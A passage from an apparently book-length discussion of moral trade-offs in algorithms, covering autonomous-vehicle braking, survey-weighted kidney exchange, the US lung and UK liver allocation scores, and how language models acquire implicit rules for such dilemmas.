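Ordinary driving still raises the moral question, because small choices shift risk between groups of people even when no single journey contains a dilemma. A car that keeps further from parked vehicles is less likely to hit someone stepping out from between them, but it drives closer to oncoming traffic. A car that drives more slowly protects pedestrians but makes its passengers' journeys longer. Shariff's "statistical trolley problem" is the sum of such choices across a fleet.

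Deciding when to brake for a pedestrian who might step into the road is another example. Braking at the first hint of movement protects pedestrians but causes more false alarms, and in each one the driver behind might hit the car. The first row of the table gives Waymo's injury crashes per billion miles, which 20,000 cars would cover in a year at 50,000 miles each. The second row is hypothetical and assumes that earlier braking would prevent eight pedestrian crashes and increase front-to-rear crashes by 10%. The last column assumes that one in five pedestrian crashes and one in 100 front-to-rear crashes causes a serious injury.

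| Setting | Pedestrian crashes | Front-to-rear crashes | Total | Crashes with a serious injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current braking | 26 | 324 | 350 | 8.4 |
| Earlier braking | 18 | 357 | 375 | 7.2 |

Earlier braking causes more crashes with injuries overall but fewer with serious ones. It adds 33 front-to-rear crashes and prevents eight pedestrian crashes, so it is an improvement only if a pedestrian crash is more than about four times as bad as a front-to-rear crash. An engineer who adjusts the braking threshold is making a judgement about that ratio, perhaps without realising it. Nobody could ever identify the eight pedestrians who avoided injury or the people hurt in the 33 extra crashes, unlike the people on the tracks in the trolley problem, who are visible.

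The company's own interests may also lead it away from the best setting. The driver behind is usually legally at fault in a rear-end crash, so other people's insurers would pay for most of the extra ones, while hitting a pedestrian can ruin a robotaxi company's reputation. These incentives favour pedestrians in this example, but they could just as easily favour passengers when the choice is between a faster journey and a slightly higher risk to people on foot.

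### Letting traffic law decide

One way to avoid ranking people is to rely on duties that drivers already have. In law, a duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable care not to injure others, and every driver owes it to everyone nearby. Chris Gerdes, an engineer at Stanford University, is a prominent advocate of building AVs on this basis. Applied to an emergency, the approach works roughly like this:

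1. The car obeys traffic law and leaves enough room to cope with mistakes that it can foresee.
2. If somebody else breaks the rules and creates a danger, the car tries to avoid them, even if it must briefly cross a lane marking.
3. It does not do so by hitting a third person who is where they are entitled to be.
4. If it cannot avoid a collision within these limits, it brakes to make the impact as mild as possible.

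Suppose five people step out against the signal and the only way to miss them is to swerve into a cyclist in the next lane. The car brakes and stays in its lane, because swerving would breach its duty to the cyclist. A utilitarian rule would make it swerve, and most Moral Machine players would probably choose that too, though the people Meder and colleagues surveyed might well accept the braking.

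The approach has the advantage that elected legislatures and courts made the rules, road users already know them, and the car does not have to estimate anyone's age or count the passengers in a minibus. It is also less open to Harris's objection about machines that punish people, because the car still does everything it can for the five who stepped out, short of shifting the harm from their mistake onto someone else. The Phoenix and Austin manoeuvres are consistent with the approach, although that does not show that Waymo follows it.

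Legal duties are a less useful guide when nobody has done anything wrong. If a tyre bursts and the car can steer only towards one of two people on the pavement, both are owed the same duty, so the law gives no reason to choose either. Legal duties can also conflict. In Waymo's software, the duty to stop for a school bus seemed to conflict with the duty to make way for priority vehicles. Courts apply the standard of "reasonable care" after a crash, so it doesn't give programmers the number they need beforehand.

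Another difficulty is that traffic law usually permits a range of behaviour and lets the driver choose within it. Both braking settings in the table above could well be lawful. In Santa Monica, the car hit the girl about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone, where the limit had risen to 25 mph, so 15 mph and 17 mph were both within the limit.

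## Using survey answers to decide who gets a kidney

Like traffic law, the medical rules for allocating organs leave some choices open. In kidney exchange, for example, software can find several matchings that save the same number of patients. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used the public's survey answers to choose between them.

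### How a kidney exchange works

People can live with one kidney, so a friend or relative of someone with kidney failure may offer to donate. Often the donor and patient are incompatible, for instance because of their blood types. A kidney exchange lets such pairs trade. In the simplest trade, between two pairs, each donor gives a kidney to the other pair's patient.

In longer cycles, each donor gives to the next pair's patient, and the last donor gives to the first pair's patient. Exchanges usually limit cycles to between two and four pairs, because surgeons have to do all the transplants at once. Otherwise, a donor could back out after their own patient had received a kidney. Many exchanges also use chains, which start with a donor who has no particular patient in mind.

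The software treats each pair as a point on a graph and draws an arrow from one pair to another if the first pair's donor can give to the second pair's patient. It then looks for the set of cycles that gives kidneys to the most patients, using each pair at most once. A large pool has too many combinations to check by hand.

Here is a small example with three pairs. Patients with blood type A cannot receive type B kidneys, or the reverse.

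| Pair | Patient's blood type | Donor's blood type | Can trade with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | A | Pair 2 |
| 2 | A | B | Pair 1 or pair 3 |
| 3 | B | A | Pair 2 |

Pair 2's donor can give only one kidney, so pair 2 can trade with pair 1 or pair 3 but not both. Trading with pair 1 saves patients 1 and 2, and trading with pair 3 saves patients 2 and 3. The standard algorithm may pick either trade, depending on details of the software.

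Freedman and colleagues used the public's answers only to break ties like this one. If one matching saved three patients and another saved two, their algorithm would choose the first, whoever the patients were.

A committee of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets priority points for the US national kidney exchange. In 2015, a match earned 150 points if the patient had previously donated an organ and 125 if at least 80% of donors would be incompatible with the patient. The algorithm looked for the combination of matches with the most points. Under an OPTN policy text (2019), every match earns 100 points plus any extras, so the extras can do more than break ties. Two matches with large extras could in principle outscore three ordinary ones.

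### Turning answers into weights

The researchers ran two surveys on Mechanical Turk in 2016 and 2017. In the first, 100 people each named four patient features that morally ought to affect who gets a kidney and four that ought not to. The table shows how often they mentioned some of these features.

| Feature | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Health affected by behaviour, such as diet or drug use | 53 | 5 |
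| Other aspects of health | 44 | 9 |
| Dependents | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |
| Contribution to society | 7 | 3 |

The question had given age as an example, which probably increased age's total. The researchers kept the top three features and gave each two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had consumed one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. This produced eight patient profiles. A new group of 289 people then each chose between the profiles in all 28 possible pairs.

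To turn the choices into weights, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each profile a weight *p* such that

P(A chosen over B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B).

This is the same as the earlier formula for learning a rule from choices if each patient's score is the logarithm of the weight. Only the ratios between weights matter, so the researchers set the highest weight to 1.

| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Other health problem | Share of comparisons won | Weight |
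|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | None | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | Cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | Frequent | None | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | None | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | Frequent | Cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | Cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70 | Frequent | None | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70 | Frequent | Cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

Participants counted frequent drinking more heavily against a patient than cancer in remission. They were close to evenly split between a 30-year-old who drank frequently and a 70-year-old who rarely drank, both otherwise healthy. The model gives the younger patient a score of 0.103 and the older one 0.070, so it predicts that about 60% of participants would choose the younger patient (0.103 / (0.103 + 0.070) ≈ 0.60).

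The adapted algorithm solves the matching problem twice. It first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then searches the matchings of that size for the one whose patients have the highest total weight. Suppose patients 1 and 3 in the example are both 30 and otherwise healthy, but only patient 3 drank frequently. The algorithm then chooses the trade between pairs 1 and 2, because patient 1's weight is 1.000 and patient 3's is 0.103.

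### Who gained and who lost

Freedman and colleagues simulated five years of daily matching, 20 times with the weights and 20 times without. Both versions matched about 62% of pairs. Without the weights, patients of every profile had about the same chance of a match. With them, the algorithm matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. Patients with any of the three highest-ranked profiles had a substantially better chance than without the weights, and those with any of the three lowest-ranked had a worse one.

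Nearly all of this difference was among pairs that were already hard to match because the patient had blood type O, the donor had type AB, or both. Patients with type O can receive kidneys only from type O donors, and donors with type AB can give only to type AB patients. Other pairs usually found a match with or without the weights. Even when the weights only break ties, they can therefore strongly affect a type O patient's chance of a transplant.

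The sizes of the weights hardly mattered. When the researchers replaced them with evenly spaced weights from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order, the results were almost identical. In a tie between two patients, the algorithm picks the one with the higher weight, however small the difference. It therefore treats a 60% majority in the survey much like a 94% one.

Freedman (2020) tried to give minority views some influence in a follow-up study, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*. Each time a pair joined the simulated exchange, the algorithm drew new weights at random from the spread of preferences in the survey. Most draws favoured young patients who rarely drank, but some did not. Patients with less popular profiles were therefore matched more often than under the fixed weights, and the algorithm still matched about 62% of patients overall.

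Freedman judged the algorithms by the rank of each matched patient's profile in the relevant randomly drawn ranking, from 1 (best) to 8. The average was 3.24 with random draws, 3.66 with fixed weights and 4.06 with no weights. This is weak evidence that random draws satisfy people better, because the random-draw algorithm was designed to follow the same rankings used to score it. A better argument for random draws is that no kind of patient has to lose every tie. The method resembles following one randomly chosen voter, with a new draw for each pair.

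### Do people give the same answer twice?

Three of the researchers behind the original method, Vincent Conitzer, Jana Schaich Borg and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, have since helped test its assumptions. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), participants compared kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six comparisons came up repeatedly, with the patients and features reordered to make the repeats harder to recognise.

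The analysis covered 19 people in one study and 52 in another. On comparisons where almost everyone agreed, individuals gave their usual answer about 99% of the time. On the four comparisons that divided people, participants departed from their usual answer between 10% and 14% of the time, while someone choosing at random would have done so about 40% of the time. Still, only five of the 52 people in the larger study never changed an answer.

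Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each participant's answers from each session. In the larger study, two models of the same person agreed on 80% of all possible comparisons, only slightly more than the 73% for models of two different people. Some of the disagreement between models of the same person comes from training each one on only about 60 answers, since even models of a simulated person who followed fixed rules agreed only 89% of the time.

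*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, analysed 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Participants departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. They did so more often when some features favoured one patient and some the other, and when the model fitted to their other answers scored the two patients almost equally. Carelessness therefore does not fully explain these departures. In the 2024 study, people also spent longer on the contested answers that departed from their usual choice.

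Some people in the larger study relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, perhaps because they were tired or had worked out what mattered most to them. An algorithm should ignore changes caused by tiredness and follow those that reflect what people value, but Keswani and colleagues point out that choices alone do not show which kind of change has occurred.

Random changes in people's answers probably do limited damage to weights based on a large survey. In one comparison from the 2024 study, 52.9% of answers favoured patient A, and people departed from their usual answer 13.6% of the time. If both patients' supporters did this equally often, about 54% of people would usually favour A, because 0.54 × 0.864 + 0.46 × 0.136 is about 0.529. The random changes make the majority look smaller but do not reverse it. However, a larger sample would not correct systematic changes, such as those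 caused by tiredness. Even random changes are a serious problem for software meant to copy one doctor's judgement.

People may also have no preference to report. In the first study in *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020), 60 people had to choose between two patients in each of 15 comparisons, while another 62 could also choose to flip a coin. The second group chose the coin flip in 275 of its 930 answers. The table shows the results for the more popular patient in each comparison and for the other patient.

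| How coin flips are counted | More popular patient | Other patient |
|---|---|---|
| No coin flip on offer | 83% | 17% |
| Flips ignored | 89% | 11% |
| Half a vote for each patient | 77% | 23% |

If people flipped coins only when they saw the patients as equivalent, the bottom row should have roughly matched the top one. McElfresh and colleagues list other possible reasons for flipping a coin, such as thinking that both options are bad or that each patient has a strong claim of a different kind. The survey behind the tie-breaking weights did not offer a coin flip, so it could not detect indecision or the reasons for it. Replacing the respondents with language models would not help, since Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Gets the Kidney?* that the models rarely express indecision even when given the option.

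### What a simple model misses

In 2024, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans about how they would choose between kidney patients (*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, 2025). Half used thresholds or otherwise did not treat a feature as a simple quantity. One participant cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many, because losing a parent would be terrible for one child or for two. Others gave weight to waiting time only once it reached about five years, having heard that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Two said that child dependents mattered only if the children, or the patient, were young.

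A standard linear model, a weighted sum of the features, cannot represent such rules. Suppose someone treats having any dependents as equivalent to five extra years of life. Patient X has two dependents and would gain 10 years, while patient Y has one and would gain 12.

| Rule | Patient X | Patient Y |
|---|---|---|
| Any dependents add 5 | 15 | 17 |
| Each dependent adds 5 | 20 | 17 |

The person would choose Y, but a linear model that counted each dependent as five years would choose X.

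Four participants changed their minds during the interview. One had said that the hours a patient could work after the transplant should not matter, but then used those hours as a sign of quality of life. Six lacked confidence in some of their decisions, and some said more information about the patients might change their choices. A survey that records only final choices would not capture these changes or doubts.

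*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that partly solves the problem with thresholds. It learns a separate curve for each feature. The curve can include a sudden step, and one feature can change the curve for another. In the model fitted to one participant's answers, the first dependent mattered much more than the second, and years of life gained mattered only if the patient had no dependents.

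The new model predicted 90% of choices in both of the 2024 stability studies, compared with 90% and 89% for a standard linear model. Its advantage was clearer, 89% to 85%, on simulated people programmed to use rules like those from the interviews. So the main objection to simple linear models here is that they can predict most of a person's choices but explain them with reasons the person would reject, and people who lose a tie are entitled to the real reasons.

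### Should the public break the ties?

The case for asking the public starts from the need to choose between patients 1 and 3, which medical compatibility and the number of transplants do not settle. A committee's points are also moral judgements, and Freedman objects that the US committee sets them opaquely and excludes most of the people who will take part in the exchange. Using the public's weights also does not appear to reduce the number of transplants.

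But a lottery would not reduce the number of transplants either, and it would not require anyone to rank patients. The public's weights therefore have to be better than chance, not just better than an arbitrary choice by the software. Whether they are better than chance depends on which patient feature is being weighted.

Drinking is a difficult case because people have different reasons for counting it against a patient. Some interviewees thought that past habits predicted whether a patient would look after the new kidney. Others thought that patients who had ignored warnings should be held accountable. Doctors can test the first claim, and if it is true, drinking belongs in the medical estimate of benefit. Counting drinking for the second reason makes the allocation a penalty, which invites Harris's objection to machines that punish people. Both reasons can lead to the same pairwise choice,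 so a weight of 0.103 for a young, otherwise healthy patient who drank frequently may reflect a mix of the two.

Criminal records are easier to reject on medical grounds, but the interviewees disagreed about these records too. Some would have counted serious violent crimes. Others said that crimes are irrelevant to the transplant, that holding someone's past against them is unfair, or that counting crimes would add to existing biases. Defenders of the public's weights can point out that the first survey let participants decide which features counted before anyone compared patients. Few participants mentioned criminal records, so the researchers left them out.

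This safeguard is useful, but it did not exclude drinking, and it works only if researchers use it. The 2025 stability study and the smaller of the two 2024 studies included past crimes among the features shown to participants. A model trained on such answers can give weight to crime even if few people would have raised it themselves.

Surveying different people could also change how patients are ranked. Freedman and colleagues did not recommend using their weights in a real exchange, because their participants might not represent the public and had no expert advice on matters such as the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission. They wanted patients, donors and surgeons to take part. According to Keswani and colleagues, earlier research found that kidney specialists focused on patients' health and preferred to leave social questions to policymakers, and that ethicists, health professionals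 and the general public favoured different allocation policies.

Unstable and divided answers are a reason to use the survey selectively. An exchange could follow the public where a large majority agrees and draw lots where opinion is close. Under this rule, the top profile in the survey above would still be favoured over the bottom one, but chance would decide between a young frequent drinker and an older rare drinker. Drawing the weights at random has a similar effect, and no one has to decide what counts as a large majority.

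Another improvement would be to ask people about policies directly. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some researchers asked people to compare whole policies for allocating ventilators and other scarce treatments, each with different effects, rather than pairs of patients. A kidney exchange could use its own simulations to tell people that their weights would not change the number of transplants, but would give some patients with type O blood a much better chance of getting a kidney than others, based on age and drinking. It could then ask whether they would still prefer the weights to a lottery.

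## Point scores for lungs and livers in national transplant systems

In the kidney exchange simulations, the public's weights only broke ties, but a national waiting list needs a rule that ranks every patient who could use a donated organ. The United States and the United Kingdom use point scores for this. The US score for lung patients is a weighted formula that the transplant community helped design. The UK score for most adult liver patients is based on how much longer a statistical model predicts they would live with a transplant.

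### The US lung score

Before March 2023, OPTN sorted lung patients into groups and ranked them by medical score only within each group. One group, for example, contained patients with the donor's blood type at hospitals within 250 nautical miles of the donor. OPTN now ranks patients by score without first sorting them into groups.

OPTN's *Guide to Calculating Lung Composite Allocation Score* defines the score as a weighted sum of eight attributes, each rated from 0 to 100%. The patient with the highest total gets the first offer. OPTN changed the weights in May 2026, as its *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) describes.

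| Component | Weight before May 2026 | Weight now |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency (expected survival over the next year without a transplant) | 25 | 23.6 |
| Expected survival over the five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Biological disadvantage (blood type, antibodies and height) | 15 | 14.2 |
| Under 18 when listed | 20 | 18.9 |
| Past living organ donor | 5 | 4.7 |
| Placement efficiency (distance between the hospitals) | 10 | 15 |

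Patients receive points for biological disadvantage because some can accept lungs from very few donors. They also receive points when the lungs would travel only a short distance, which makes transport cheaper and simpler.

The weights are only half of the formula, because each rating also has its own scale. If *d* is the number of days a patient would be expected to live over the next year without a transplant, the urgency rating is

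(25^(1 − *d*/365) − 1) / 24.

The curve for expected survival without a transplant is steepest for the sickest patients. A fall from 300 days to 200 adds about 2.5 points, and a fall from 200 to 100 adds about 6. The component for survival after a transplant has the same weight, but its scale is a straight line, so every extra 100 days adds 1.3 points.

### Two candidates compared

The guide works through some invented candidates. One is a 16-year-old who would probably live for 347 of the next 365 days without a transplant. Another is a 69-year-old who once donated an organ and would probably live for 200 of those days without a transplant.

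| Component | 16-year-old | 69-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| Survival after a transplant | 21.3 | 16.4 |
| Biological disadvantage | 14.1 | 3.4 |
| Under 18 when listed | 18.9 | 0 |
| Past living donor | 0 | 4.7 |
| Placement efficiency | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| **Total** | **67.6** | **40.7** |

The 16-year-old comes first by 27 points, although the 69-year-old is likely to die much sooner. Even the maximum urgency score would bring the older candidate to only 61.1. The younger candidate would still lead by 8 points without the points for being under 18.

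The rest of the gap comes mostly from biology. The 16-year-old is 91 cm tall, has blood type O and has antibodies that rule out all but about one donor in a million. The computer ranks only patients who could medically accept the lungs on offer, so this candidate would hardly ever appear on a list, while the 69-year-old would appear on many. It is reasonable to give priority to someone who may never get another chance. The 18.9 points for youth reflect a different kind of judgement, that children should have priority whatever their medical prospects.

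### How the weights were chosen

OPTN's contractor, the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), says its team first analysed thousands of earlier rankings to work out which preferences the old policy implied. Because this analysis couldn't show which preferences the policy ought to reflect, the team also asked people directly.

From 4 August to 1 October 2020, OPTN's lung committee ran an exercise open to the transplant community (OPTN, 2020). Participants saw two attributes at a time and rated how much more important one was than the other, rather than choosing between patients as in the kidney surveys. The exercise used the Analytic Hierarchy Process, which turns these comparisons into weights. For example, if someone thinks that urgency and survival matter equally and that each is three times as important as efficiency, the weights are in the ratio 3:3:1, or about 43%, 43% and 14%.

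The answers were advisory. Committee members discussed the results and prepared to repeat the exercise themselves that October. According to Valapour et al., several rounds of preference analysis led to weights of 15% for biological disadvantage and 20% for patient access. The final score kept biological disadvantage at 15% but raised patient access to 25%, which included the points for both children and past donors.

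The committee wanted more evidence before it settled the weights for urgency, survival and efficiency, so researchers simulated six versions of the score. Physician's Weekly reports that deaths on the waiting list fell by 36% to 47% in these simulations. They fell most when urgency had a high weight and efficiency a low one. The version that took effect gave urgency and survival 25% each and efficiency 10%.

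The public therefore had less direct influence than the participants in the Pittsburgh food-donation study, whose models ranked the recipients. That is defensible, because people comparing "urgency" with "efficiency" in the abstract cannot know how many lives depend on the answer, but a simulation can estimate the number. It also makes it hard to tell how much consulting the public changed the score. The comparisons could not determine the shape of the urgency curve, which affects the ranking as much as the weight does.

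### Effects since 2023

In an early study reported by OR Manager, Mary Raddawi and colleagues at Columbia University followed 24,368 patients listed since February 2015 and found that deaths on the waiting list, the main measure, fell under the new score. The study compared periods before and after the score was introduced, so other changes in transplantation may have contributed.

Transplant rates for patients with blood type O dropped soon after the score took effect, according to Neeraj Sinha, who works at a transplant institution, in a public comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*. As in kidney exchange, these patients depend on type O donors, and they had lost the priority that the old system gave to patients with exactly the donor's blood type. Sinha says the simulations had underestimated the effect of losing this priority. OPTN revised the blood type points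 in September 2023, and type O patients' transplant rates improved.

A second problem led to the 2026 weights. In October 2025 the federal agency that oversees OPTN reported that more lungs were going to patients out of ranked order, a rise that coincided with the new score. This is serious because the weights have no effect on an organ that bypasses the list. On 20 November 2025 OPTN's board voted in an emergency action to raise the weight of placement efficiency from 10% to 15%, so that fewer distant hospitals would appear near the top of each list. The other weights fell in proportion. The change took effect on 7 May 2026 and lapses after 12 months unless the board adopts it permanently.

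The weight rose by half, but the rule changed more than that because the board also replaced the distance scale. Under the old formulas, a patient at a hospital 1,000 nautical miles from the donor scored about 1.3 points less than one at 400 miles. Under the new formula, the difference is 9 points, which is about seven times as large and about as many points as a patient with only 100 days to live gets for urgency.

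Commenters objected to both the change and the way the board made it. Several wrote that the lung committee had unanimously opposed it and there had been no public comment beforehand. One of them, a transplant recipient, cited a letter in which 17 patient groups said early modelling had suggested more deaths among high-risk patients. An anonymous transplant physician wrote that out-of-order allocation had already fallen to its earlier level, which would make the change unnecessary. Sinha suggested that if distance had to count for more, the points should come only from the allowance for children, who would still be far ahead.

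OPTN will report the effects every three months, which should provide better evidence. The objection to the procedure is already convincing, because nearly six months passed between the emergency vote and the start of the new rule, leaving time to consult the people who had helped set the original weights.

OPTN planned to move every organ to this kind of score, starting with lungs. OPTN (2022) ran the same exercise for kidneys from 27 January to 23 March 2022. Its 431 participants compared goals such as waiting time, access for past donors and efficiency. The board's 2025 resolution covers every active policy that gives points for placement efficiency but rewrites only the lung policy, which suggests that no other organ had moved to such a score by then.

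### The UK liver scheme

The UK liver scheme, which is run by the public body NHS Blood and Transplant, began on 20 March 2018. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), its basic principle came from a working unit set up in November 2013 to compare ways of offering livers. A year later, the unit recommended ranking patients by benefit. NHS Blood and Transplant wanted few deaths on the waiting list and long survival from the day a patient joined it.

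The British Liver Trust, a charity, explains the ways of ranking patients that the NHS considered. Ranking by need puts the sickest patients first. Ranking by utility favours those who would live longest after a transplant. Ranking by benefit combines the two by favouring those who would gain the most extra life.

For each liver, the computer calculates every eligible patient's Transplant Benefit Score:

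benefit = expected survival with this liver − expected survival on the waiting list,

where both terms count only the next five years. The prediction uses 16 facts about the patient, including age, blood test results and the type of liver disease, and six about the donor.

The score does not cover every liver. The scheme first offers livers to the most urgent patients and some other groups. It then reserves a random 10% of the remaining livers for patients with certain less common problems, such as unbearable itching, and ranks these patients by waiting time. Doctors at each transplant centre choose who receives livers from donors whose hearts had stopped. These livers have accounted for about a quarter of transplants since 2018.

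### Why a five-year limit matters

In the illustration below, a 30-year-old and a 65-year-old both need a liver. Neither would live more than five years without one.

| Expected years of life | 30-year-old | 65-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Without a transplant | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| With a transplant, counting the first five years | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| **Benefit over five years** | **1.8** | **3.7** |
| With a transplant, counting the whole of life | 25 | 10 |
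| **Benefit over the whole of life** | **22.5** | **9.3** |

The liver goes to the 65-year-old if only five years count and to the 30-year-old if the whole lifetime counts. The five-year limit also reverses the ranking by utility, and only the ranking by need is the same either way.

The limit also weakens the part of the formula meant to distinguish benefit from need. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that about 85% of recipients survive for five years, so expected survival with a transplant is about 4.5 years for most groups. Because this term hardly varies, the scheme mostly ranks patients by how soon they would die without a transplant. Younger patients tend to survive longer on the list, so they score lower.

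A patient group warned of this in 2015, three years before the scheme began. It said the limit underestimated what younger patients would gain, and that while waiting they also lost years in which they might have built a career or started a family.

Younger patients do seem to be at a disadvantage, though its size is disputed. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm following longer waits* cites NHS figures from 2023 showing that younger patients waited 156 days longer on average than those over 60. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, quotes research in which some older patients not ill enough to join the list had a higher predicted benefit than many younger patients with severe disease.

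Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times that nobody under 45 could score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in three years, and another 285 by other routes. These figures disprove Trivedi's claim as he put it, but they don't show that younger patients have a fair chance, because that depends on how many were waiting and how ill they were.

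A longer wait is not unfair in itself if the people who wait are those best able to survive it. But the score counts only survival, and patients' testimonies describe other harms from waiting. One patient wrote, "I wasn't living; I was existing." This patient was too ill to work by the second year and received a liver at 39, after waiting more than three years.

### Has the scheme saved lives?

Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, found that deaths on the waiting list fell in the scheme's first two years and that survival after transplants did not fall. Some of the researchers had helped develop the scheme. It also replaced regional allocation with a national list, so the score may not be the only reason for the results.

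Later figures are less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, which covers the period up to September 2025, reports that before the scheme, 10% to 11% of adults died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%, depending on the year. The waiting list has also grown, which can raise deaths however patients are ranked.

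### The dispute over cancer

The score also produced strange results for patients with liver cancer. Attia, Rowe and colleagues criticised it in the Lancet in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (2023). According to Narayanan and colleagues, their main finding was that the model predicted longer survival on the waiting list for a patient with cancer than for an otherwise identical patient without it. Longer predicted survival without a transplant lowers the score because it reduces the predicted benefit of a transplant. Cancer patients rarely received livers through the score in its first three years.

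Narayanan and colleagues suggest an explanation. The developers fitted separate models to patients with and without cancer, using different data, and the cancer patients in the data may have been healthier in other ways. Each model could then look sensible on its own, and the fault would appear only when someone entered the same patient's details into both.

A reader commenting on their essay cites a defence by other doctors, who say that cancer patients often have more stable livers and that the cancer may return after an early transplant. These points could justify giving cancer patients lower priority on average, but they do not explain why adding cancer to a patient's record, with everything else unchanged, should increase the patient's predicted survival time.

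NHS Blood and Transplant updated the model's estimates on 4 October 2022, and in May 2023 it stopped considering whether patients without cancer were in hospital. In April 2025, the seven patient organisations were still asking whether the correction for cancer had worked.

### The review and what has changed

NHS Blood and Transplant reviewed the whole scheme in 2025, with a survey of patients and their families. The draft report of that September recommended far-reaching changes, according to the response in PSC Support's *NLOS*. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease that often begins in early adulthood. The recommendations included:

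- a score that measures need, including quality of life as well as the risk of death
- no use of age as an unadjusted factor
- an appeals process for patients
- a calculator with which patients could work out their own scores
- a single system for cancer, the less common conditions and other liver disease, with extra points for some diagnoses

Patients have good reason to want the calculator. Narayanan and colleagues describe how Sarah Meredith, 31, discovered by accident that a score would decide her place on the waiting list. When she asked how it worked, NHS staff repeatedly told her she would not understand. She learned how the score affected younger patients from an unofficial web calculator built by a surgeon's team.

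The review was complete by the end of 2025. Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that Ian Rowe, one of the critics who wrote to the Lancet, would help to lead the next phase. PSC Support noted that some adjustments to the scheme had still not been made more than five years after officials agreed to them. In July 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* page still described the benefit score as the method in use.

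Ranking by need would still put the 65-year-old in the example first, because they have less time left. If the two patients were equally ill, their ages would no longer affect their ranking, so the younger one would get no credit for the extra decades of life. Some people who object to the five-year limit may therefore be disappointed with ranking by need.

### A moral question settled by the available data

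The developers chose five years because they had no data for a longer period. This is a normal reason in statistics, but here the choice determined how much a young adult's later life counts.

The moral case for such a limit is that it treats the next five years as equally valuable to everyone and does not penalise people who have fewer years ahead because of age or disability. The case against it rests on the years of life at stake and on the "fair innings" argument. The limit took effect without anyone having to settle this disagreement. The working unit had chosen to maximise benefit, and the limit then changed what "benefit" meant.

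The choice to stop the prediction at five years was also hard to notice. NHS Blood and Transplant publishes a list of the 22 facts that go into the score, and someone checking for unfairness would naturally look there. Narayanan and colleagues argue that what a model predicts often matters more than its inputs. Someone who removed age from the list would still not have learned about the five-year limit.

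The US lung score involves the same choice, but its effect is easier to see. The earlier score counted survival for one year after a transplant, and the current one counts five years. The longer period gives more credit to patients who are likely to live longer, and they are often younger. Two doctors who run the lung transplant programme at Tampa General Hospital complained in the 2026 comments that the weight on long-term survival already put older patients at a disadvantage. They want long-term survival to count for less, while British critics want survival counted over a longer period, which suggests that better data alone won't settle how much it should count.

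Narayanan and colleagues also argue that relying on prediction tends to lead to utilitarian rules, because lives and years are easier to count than what a patient deserves. They say no committee would want to decide how many points a patient should lose for drinking. The lung score shows that this tendency can be avoided, since its designers gave children 20 points and past donors five without basing either figure on a prediction. Because both figures were visible, Sinha was able to propose changing one of them.

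A health service could ask the public about the time horizon in the same way. Most people cannot judge a survival model, but they can say whether a liver should go to the 30-year-old or the 65-year-old in the table above. Statisticians would need to warn them that predictions are much less reliable over 25 years than over five. If the public wanted later years to count, the service could extend the horizon as far as the data allowed, or openly add points for younger patients, as the lung score does for children.

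## Language models faced with crash and allocation dilemmas

The designers of the lung and liver scores wrote down their formulas, so critics could find and dispute the five-year limit. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will also choose between two patients or two groups of road users when asked. Nobody wrote down the decision rule its answers imply, so researchers have to infer it by asking many questions.

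### How a model acquires a rule

Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. That text probably includes philosophers' arguments about trolleys, medical guidelines and news stories about the Moral Machine, so the model learns what people tend to write about such choices. Nothing in this training requires it to weigh the values at stake, as Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do large language models rank moral values?*

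Next, people compare the model's answers, and developers train it to give more answers like the ones people prefer. The raters mostly judge whether answers are helpful, honest and harmless, rather than how to resolve dilemmas such as who should get a kidney, but a general preference for cautious or generous answers can also affect how the model responds to those dilemmas. Developers also write principles and train the model to follow them.

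Researchers can still measure the resulting rule. Before answering, a model assigns a probability to each possible next word. Suppose it gives 80% to "A" and 20% to "B" when asked which of two patients should get a kidney. Under the formula used earlier to learn a rule from choices, A's score is about 1.4 higher than B's. If the probability of "A" falls to 50% when the researcher adds that A drinks heavily, the model's rule gives heavy drinking a weight of about -1.4, which no developer chose.

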